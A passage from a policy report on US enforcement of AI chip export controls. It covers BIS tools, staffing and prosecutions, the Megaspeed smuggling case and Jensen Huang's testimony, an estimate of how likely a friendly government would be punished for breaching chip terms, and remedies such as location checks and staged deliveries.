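The November rule probably restores part of what the UAE rule removed. BIS placed the new control among its restrictions on particular uses, and approved Emirati recipients must still obey those restrictions under the July rule. G42 therefore seems to need a license to provide a Chinese company with computing power above the threshold. The earlier license conditions may have been stricter for computing power below the threshold.

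BIS also began to require licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.

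The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the rule, according to a BIS (2026) press release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that before. The rule appeared days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down over his relationship with an executive at a customer that officials suspected of smuggling. This suggests that the White House wanted to act quickly and did not want to leave the work to BIS.

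The rule could still change. BIS is taking public comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

### What BIS and other departments can do about a breach

American officials have a wider choice of responses to a chip violation than to a violation by an arms buyer, mainly because they can act against a single company:

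- **Site checks.** BIS officers visit a foreign buyer before approving a license or after delivery.
- **License action.** BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a license without notice. For an approved recipient in the UAE, which has no license to lose, BIS would have to change the list of approved names.
- **"Is informed" letters.** BIS tells an exporter that it needs a license to ship to a particular customer. It can send these letters privately.
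- **The Entity List.** This public blacklist names foreign companies and other parties that cannot receive specified American goods without a license, which BIS often refuses.
- **Denial orders.** BIS bars a person or company from taking part in American exports.
- **Fines.** The maximum is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation. On a $100 million shipment, a fine could therefore reach $200 million.
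- **Prosecution.** The Justice Department can seek prison sentences of up to 20 years for willful violations.

BIS's enforcement chief, Peters, called the financial penalties too weak to deter violators, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. He compared the $374,000 limit with a maximum of $1.2 million for each violation involving military exports. The difference matters mostly for small shipments, because BIS's other limit rises with the value of the goods.

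BIS could also quickly change how it treats a whole country. The Export Control Reform Act exempts such rules from the usual notice, public comment and delayed effective date, which allowed the UAE's new status to take effect the day BIS announced it. BIS could withdraw that status just as quickly, without finding that anyone broke a term.

### Staff and site checks

BIS carried out more than 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, according to the text of a House bill on Congress.wiki. That is several times the number of Blue Lantern checks the State Department began in fiscal 2025. But the BIS checks cover all the goods the agency controls, from chemicals to aircraft parts, and no public figure shows how many concerned AI chips. BIS also handled more than 45,000 license applications in 2024.

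According to the same bill, 11 export control officers were posted abroad in 2025. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* gives a later count of 25, which may reflect new postings or a different way of counting. Either number is small for a trade that runs through dozens of countries.

Officers verified less than 1% of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong, according to a June 2026 audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general (Commerce OIG 2026). Another audit by the same office found weaknesses in how BIS picked high-risk shipments to check, recorded the results and followed up on possible violations. BIS agreed with four of that audit's six recommendations. GAO had found similar gaps in how the State Department recorded and followed up on suspected arms violations.

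Officers who visit a data center can confirm that the chips are in their racks, but they may learn little about who is using them from another country. To enforce the November rule, officers will also need to know who the data center's customers are and who owns those customers.

GAO found that BIS had 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024 and no long-term plan for how many people it needed. Its enforcement arm had 247 of those positions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). In its budget request for fiscal 2026, BIS (2025) reported an average of 26 cases and 19 further leads for each enforcement agent, far more than at comparable agencies. BIS has a reason to stress its workload when it asks for money, but critics of the administration also think it has too few people.

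Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026. For 2027 the administration asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions, including nearly 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more officers abroad, according to Torres Trade Law. Most of the new staff would need time to learn the work, so even full funding would not help much before the G42 approval expires in April.

### Prosecutions and fines

By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations into the smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026). The statement does not include the names of the cases or the number of defendants convicted.

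In one of the larger cases to become public, a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Prosecutors said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips by falsifying shipping papers. In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people in Florida with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China, partly through Malaysia and Thailand.

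Financial penalties also grew. Peters said BIS's enforcement arm cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and generated $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties and more than $81 million in criminal forfeitures. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that penalties before the Trump administration had been "anemic" (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

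These totals cover all kinds of exports, and some of the largest penalties did not involve smuggled chips. Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. The totals are therefore good evidence that BIS will punish an American company that breaks its rules, but weaker evidence of how it would treat a foreign buyer of AI chips.

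### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, is the most prominent foreign buyer that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Its executive Alice Huang reportedly helped arrange $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, and American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

BIS opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 its agents asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no-sell" list. The same month, American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took over the case as a criminal investigation.

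Officials disagree about the reason for the transfer. The joint statement presents it as the next step after the inspection. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the work at Commerce stopped suddenly late in 2025. Nvidia's general counsel had emailed the agents to ask about the case and said that Kessler had given permission. According to the Times's sources, officials moved the case to keep this contact from compromising it. Both accounts could be partly true, but the second suggests that a large exporter could reach the officials who supervise investigations of its customers.

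When Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, BIS had neither put the company on the Entity List nor sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter about it, according to an Nvidia statement quoted in Gioino (2026), *'Troubling and potentially telling'*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. The first known material consequence for Megaspeed therefore came from its supplier rather than the government, though the request for records the month before may well have prompted Nvidia to act.

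Huang had long denied that anyone was diverting Nvidia's advanced chips to China. On December 1, 2026, after returning as chief executive, he answered questions from House members in private for 11 hours. His prepared statement said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. According to Gregory Meeks of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang had agreed under oath by the end of the day that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China.

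Two days later he repeated this publicly to the Senate Banking Committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he testified to learning of the government's investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. He said Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look at some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centers. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules but could not control where its chips went after a sale.

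Huang's admission is strong evidence that smuggling takes place, because Nvidia had good reason to keep denying it. The admission is much less useful for judging its scale. The House committee's Republican majority said he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped those sales.

The Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that his committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. Congress can therefore investigate a chip violation without a formal notice from the executive branch, but here it held its hearings about a year and a half after the inspection in Singapore.

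### No known penalty for a partner government

The new license requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand is the nearest thing to a penalty for partner countries, though by the standard used for arms buyers it is a precaution. It burdens the five countries because it can delay or block purchases by local companies while sparing American ones. But BIS justified it by the risk of diversion and is not known to have accused any of the five governments of breaking a promise. Singapore's police had even helped with the inspection of Megaspeed.

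A government has not necessarily done anything wrong when smugglers operate in its country, and it may be the ally American investigators most need. A case where the government itself had received chips and passed them on would be harder. This could hardly have happened in the UAE before July 2026, because the large buyers there were companies. Now the UAE's ministries and armed forces can hold advanced chips in their own name, and BIS has one officer's post in the country to track them.

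## Estimating whether broken chip terms would be punished

A friendly government that broke the terms on its American AI chips would probably escape punishment. The estimated chance of a penalty is about 12% if servers disappear from its data center, 2% if it gives a Chinese company hidden remote access, and less than 1% if it uses the chips for repression. These estimates come from multiplying the illustrative figures below, which are judgments based on the arms record and recent smuggling cases. A reader who disagrees with a figure can replace it and redo the multiplication.

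### How to calculate the chance

Before a recipient pays for a breach, someone normally has to detect it, American officials have to confirm it, and they have to decide on a penalty. The chance of punishment is therefore:

*chance of detection × chance of confirmation if detected × chance of a penalty if confirmed*

With illustrative chances of 50%, 40% and 50% for the three steps, the chance of punishment is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10. The recipient would escape punishment nine times in ten, even though no single step is very unlikely.

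Making confirmation certain would raise the chance of punishment most, because confirmation is the least likely step. If officials confirmed every breach they detected, the chance would reach 25%. If they instead detected every breach, or penalized every breach they confirmed, it would reach only 20%.

The evidence on detection comes from smuggling. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, while public allegations covered nearly 300,000. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and investigators noticed about 25% of the diverted computing power, within a range of 10% to 80%, though a note to the study puts the upper limit at 60%. Using 10% in the example lowers the chance of punishment to 2%, and using 80% raises it to 16%.

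Epoch AI's 25% figure is an informed guess based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also provides little information about small diversions, because nearly 90% of the alleged total comes from two cases, Megaspeed and a scheme involving employees of Supermicro, an American server maker.

A 40% chance of confirmation may be too high. State had recorded a clear finding in just under a third of the closed arms cases on the Pentagon's list. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes a CBS News report that dozens of Commerce Department investigations into Nvidia chips nearly stopped in 2025, and that frustrated investigators began passing cases to the FBI. "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said. The department says it acted "strictly by the book" in the Megaspeed case. But more than two years after that inquiry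 began, no charges were public, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

The 50% chance of a penalty matches the share of arms notices to Congress that led to a suspension. Only 20% of confirmed arms violations led to a clear punishment, and using that figure instead would cut the result to 4%.

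The multiplication leaves out penalties that officials impose on suspicion alone. Reagan withheld cluster munitions from Israel without confirming a violation, and BIS can refuse a license to a buyer it suspects. If officials penalized 10% of the breaches they had detected but not confirmed, that would add 3 percentage points (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.03) and bring the total to 13%.

### Whether the penalty would outweigh the gain

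Suppose a dealer diverts servers with a list price of $100 million. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the list price, so the dealer gains $50 million to $100 million before costs. The maximum fine on that shipment is $200 million. At a 10% chance of punishment, the expected fine is $20 million, so the diversion is still profitable. The chance of punishment would have to be at least 25%, and perhaps 50%, for the fine alone to make the diversion unprofitable. The risk of prison may deter an individual at a lower chance of punishment.

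A government is less likely to break chip terms for a resale profit than for goodwill in Beijing, rent from a Chinese customer or a better surveillance system, and it risks losing future chips. If the chance of punishment is 10%, the penalty must outweigh the gain from the breach more than ten times over to deter it. For the UAE, which hoped to import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a long cutoff would probably be a large enough loss, but a delay of a few weeks would not. Most arms suspensions were narrow or short, so a government that studied them would have little reason to expect a long cutoff.

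### Three possible breaches

The estimates below are for a data center owned by a friendly state or its national AI company. Punishment here means a material loss to that state or company, so a fine on an American exporter does not count.

| Breach | Detection | Confirmation | Penalty | Chance of punishment | Closest arms case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers missing at an inspection | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 12% | Iraq's Abrams tanks |
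| Hidden remote access for a Chinese company | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2% | Patriot technology, 1992 |
| Repression or an undeclared military use | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6% | Guatemala's Jeeps |

**Missing servers.** American officials were able to count Iraq's tanks, learn which ones had reached militias and press for their return. They could do much the same with servers, because inspectors know where a state's data center is and can compare serial numbers with export records. Once an inspector finds that servers are missing, detection is no longer in doubt, so the estimated chance of punishment doubles from 12% to 24%.

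But servers are much easier to fake than tanks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the 2026 indictment of three men linked to Supermicro. The men allegedly hid the shipment of servers to China by setting out non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

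A real shortfall can also be hard to interpret. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to a press report that Epoch AI quotes. But Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A friendly government could say that its missing servers were in storage or at another site. If they turned up at an unapproved site in the same country, the case would more closely resemble that of Pakistan's F-16s, to which the United States responded with only a letter.

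The United States would also have less immediate leverage over chip buyers than it had over Iraq, which needed American contractors to keep its tanks running. Data centers routinely replace failed chips themselves, so a threat to withhold future deliveries would matter more than a threat to stop maintenance.

Inspectors at a data center could find every chip in its rack and still not detect that a Chinese company was using the chips from abroad. American inspectors faced a similar limit in Israel, where they could count the Patriot missiles but could not tell what China had learned about them.

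Unlike a leaked document, remote use leaves accounts, payments and network records, and the United States can stop further use without recovering anything. But the data center's owner holds most of those records. In one suspected case, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives of data to train AI models on Nvidia chips there. Journalists noticed because the engineers traveled, and the case would have been much harder to spot if they had logged in from China. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports, according to Fortune (2025).

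Violations are also hard to confirm for a legal reason. Renting chips abroad to Chinese customers was generally lawful until BIS's November 2026 rule. Officials now have to show that the computing power exceeded the rule's threshold and that the supplier knew who would use it. If they can show both, they might respond firmly, judging by the Harpy dispute, in which the Pentagon stopped sharing F-35 information with Israel.

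A government could obtain chips for research and then use them to track its critics or for undeclared military work. Guatemala's government used Jeeps meant for border task forces to intimidate an anti-corruption commission, and lost further equipment as a result. But the Jeeps drove past the American embassy with weapons mounted, and misused chips would be harder to spot because a server that analyzes citizens' messages looks like any other server. Guatemala was also receiving the Jeeps free, while a chip buyer would be paying. The Saudi airstrikes in Yemen, which the State Department may never have investigated as misuse, are probably a better guide to how the United States would respond.

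The use might not break a term. The UAE's armed forces may now receive advanced chips without a license. According to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026), the July 2026 rule also lifted a ban on exports to the UAE for use in certain rockets and drones, although other restrictions can still apply. The unpublished conditions on the earlier licenses for G42 and Humain may not have prohibited repression.

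### Reasons to expect firmer enforcement than for arms

Both parties in Congress want to keep advanced chips from China. At Huang's December hearing, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that senators were "of one mind" on national security. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had never met an American who wanted China's military to use American AI against the United States. Both statements are in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). After the Supermicro indictment in March, senators had written to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, asking him to consider suspending licenses for chips going to China and to intermediaries in Southeast Asia (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

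Fear of China has not reliably produced penalties. No sanctions on Israel are known to have followed the Lavi investigation. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reported that the administration's first policy response to the Nvidia scandal was the November rule. The rule restricts future exports but penalizes nobody for past ones. Alarm about China therefore makes new restrictions likely, but it is weaker evidence that the United States would punish a friendly government for an old breach.

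Officials can also fine a company without starting a dispute with its government. In March 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick promised much larger fines, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Expect 'Dramatic Increase' in Export Penalties, Commerce Secretary Says* (2025). CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reported that penalties were rising by September 2026.

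Fines work best against companies with money or staff in the United States. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but the Justice Department needs an indictment and extradition to arrest people abroad. A friendly government is unlikely to hand over managers who followed its orders. A large fine on a state-owned company would probably start a quarrel with its government.

Buyers want new chips every year, which gives Washington repeated chances to withhold them. Buyers also have few alternatives, since Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A country that loses access to American fighters can more easily turn to another supplier. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that the United States should use this advantage, for instance by making further chip exports conditional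 on limits to Gulf investment in Chinese AI companies.

But Gulf states have leverage too. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* points out that they could freeze payments, go back to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips in their territory. Installed chips would also keep working during a suspension. The threat to withhold new chips is still the best reason to expect more from chip terms than from arms terms, if officials are willing to carry it out.

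### Reasons to expect weaker enforcement

A suspension costs American companies sales, and in the Gulf it could also reduce their computing power. Under the preliminary deal with the UAE, 80% of the chips were to go to American companies operating data centers there. Those companies would presumably lobby against a general halt. BIS could avoid most of that opposition by stopping deliveries to G42 alone, since it approves recipients in the UAE by name. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, which shows that a supplier will sometimes give up a large customer when investigators start asking questions.

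Recipients' investments make officials reluctant to offend them. Leber and colleagues note that the approvals of November 2025 came after the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. They suggest that such ties may also have helped the UAE win its new status in July 2026, but do not show that the ties were decisive.

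Washington can also bargain for investment. The Commerce Department reportedly authorized the 2025 sales only after pressing the UAE to keep its investment promises, so it was willing to withhold chips from an important partner, at least over money. It is less certain that it would do so over a security breach, because a penalty could put the investment at risk.

Strategic favors can also bring leniency. The July rule cited the UAE's help against Iran and gave the country a status that neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia has, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). Similarly, in *American Weapons in the Wrong Hands*, Vittori (2019) complained that arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE continued even though both countries had a history of diverting weapons to militias.

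But gratitude may not last, as Pakistan learned in 1990. Leber and colleagues think the UAE's status could be vulnerable if regional relations shift or Washington's leadership changes. A forecast of whether the United States would punish a breach in 2027 could therefore be wrong for the same breach in 2030.

The Trump administration has argued that blanket restrictions may push allies and emerging markets toward Chinese suppliers, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. That is a reasonable argument against refusing chips to whole regions, but a much weaker one against penalizing one recipient for a proven breach, especially while China has so few advanced chips to offer.

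Smugglers and private middlemen probably face a greater risk of punishment than the arms record suggests, since officials can prosecute them without punishing an ally. There is much less reason to expect Washington to be tougher on friendly governments over chips than it was over arms.

### Remedies for weak detection

Location checks could reveal that chips had left the country. A trusted server at a known place sends a chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, because each chip holds its own secret key. The response time limits how far away the chip can be. A signal in optical fiber covers roughly 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away.

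Avellar and Grunewald rate this method highly effective. They estimate that it would cost under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The checks do not work while chips are in transit, and an owner can disguise a chip's location by rerouting the signal. The checks also do not detect remote use, so a chip in Abu Dhabi would pass every check while a Chinese company was using it.

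The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In July, senators expected to add it to the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Congress was still considering further chip controls when Huang testified in December.

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey 2026) calls the bill a practical solution. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that the checks would create weaknesses hackers could exploit. Avellar and Grunewald propose limiting the location software's contact with the rest of the chip, which should reduce that risk but would not remove it.

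Another method they rate highly needs no new technology in the chips. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner who had sent a chip to China probably couldn't get it back in that time. BIS would first need a register of who owns which chips, and embassy staff would need training to recognize replicas.

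To check remote access, auditors would have to compare the computing power a data center provides with its list of customers. Avellar and Grunewald rate such audits only moderately effective. Employees may be a better source, because they often know who the real customer is. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers for credible information, according to Senator Warner's office (2026).

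### Remedies for weak confirmation

Better detection achieves little if investigations stall. GAO recommended deadlines for the State Department's arms investigations, and Congress could set similar ones for BIS, such as 180 days to report whether it had confirmed a breach, ruled one out or reached no conclusion.

A deadline alone would reward a recipient that stalled, as the UAE reportedly did over its armored vehicles. The rule should therefore treat a refusal to provide access or records as a mark against the recipient, as the State Department already does in its checks on commercial arms buyers.

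Publishing results would make it harder for officials to drop a case quietly or clear a partner without giving reasons, and would show other buyers what happens to violators. But publication could compromise a prosecution or an intelligence source, and some governments would cooperate less if they expected public embarrassment. BIS could reduce these problems by publishing the outcome and the term at issue but not the evidence, and by delaying publication until prosecutors had finished.

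### Remedies for weak penalties

Staged deliveries would help most when officials have confirmed a breach but hesitate to act. BIS could release each batch of chips only after the recipient passed an audit of the previous one, so it would need no special decision to stop supplies. Chips suit this method better than Pakistan's F-16s did, because buyers keep wanting newer models.

In the UAE, BIS would first have to withdraw some of the concessions it made in July. It could do so when G42's approval expires in April 2027, by requiring a security audit as well as G42's conversion into an American company.

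Congress or BIS could also set penalties in advance. The New Lines Institute (2026) proposed basing American cooperation with the UAE on how often chip diversions occur and when. Under such a scale, one diversion might pause the next shipment, and repeated diversions might end the recipient's approval.

Severe automatic penalties can backfire because officials who dislike the consequences may avoid confirming a breach. This may help explain why formal determinations under the AECA are so rare, and why presidents kept certifying Pakistan under the Pressler Amendment until 1990. If an automatic cutoff raised the chance of penalizing a confirmed breach from 50% to 90% but cut the chance of confirmation from 40% to 20%, the overall chance of punishment would fall from 10% to 9% (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9). A smaller automatic penalty, such as holding the next shipment until the owner accounts for every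 missing server, would give officials less reason to avoid confirming a breach.
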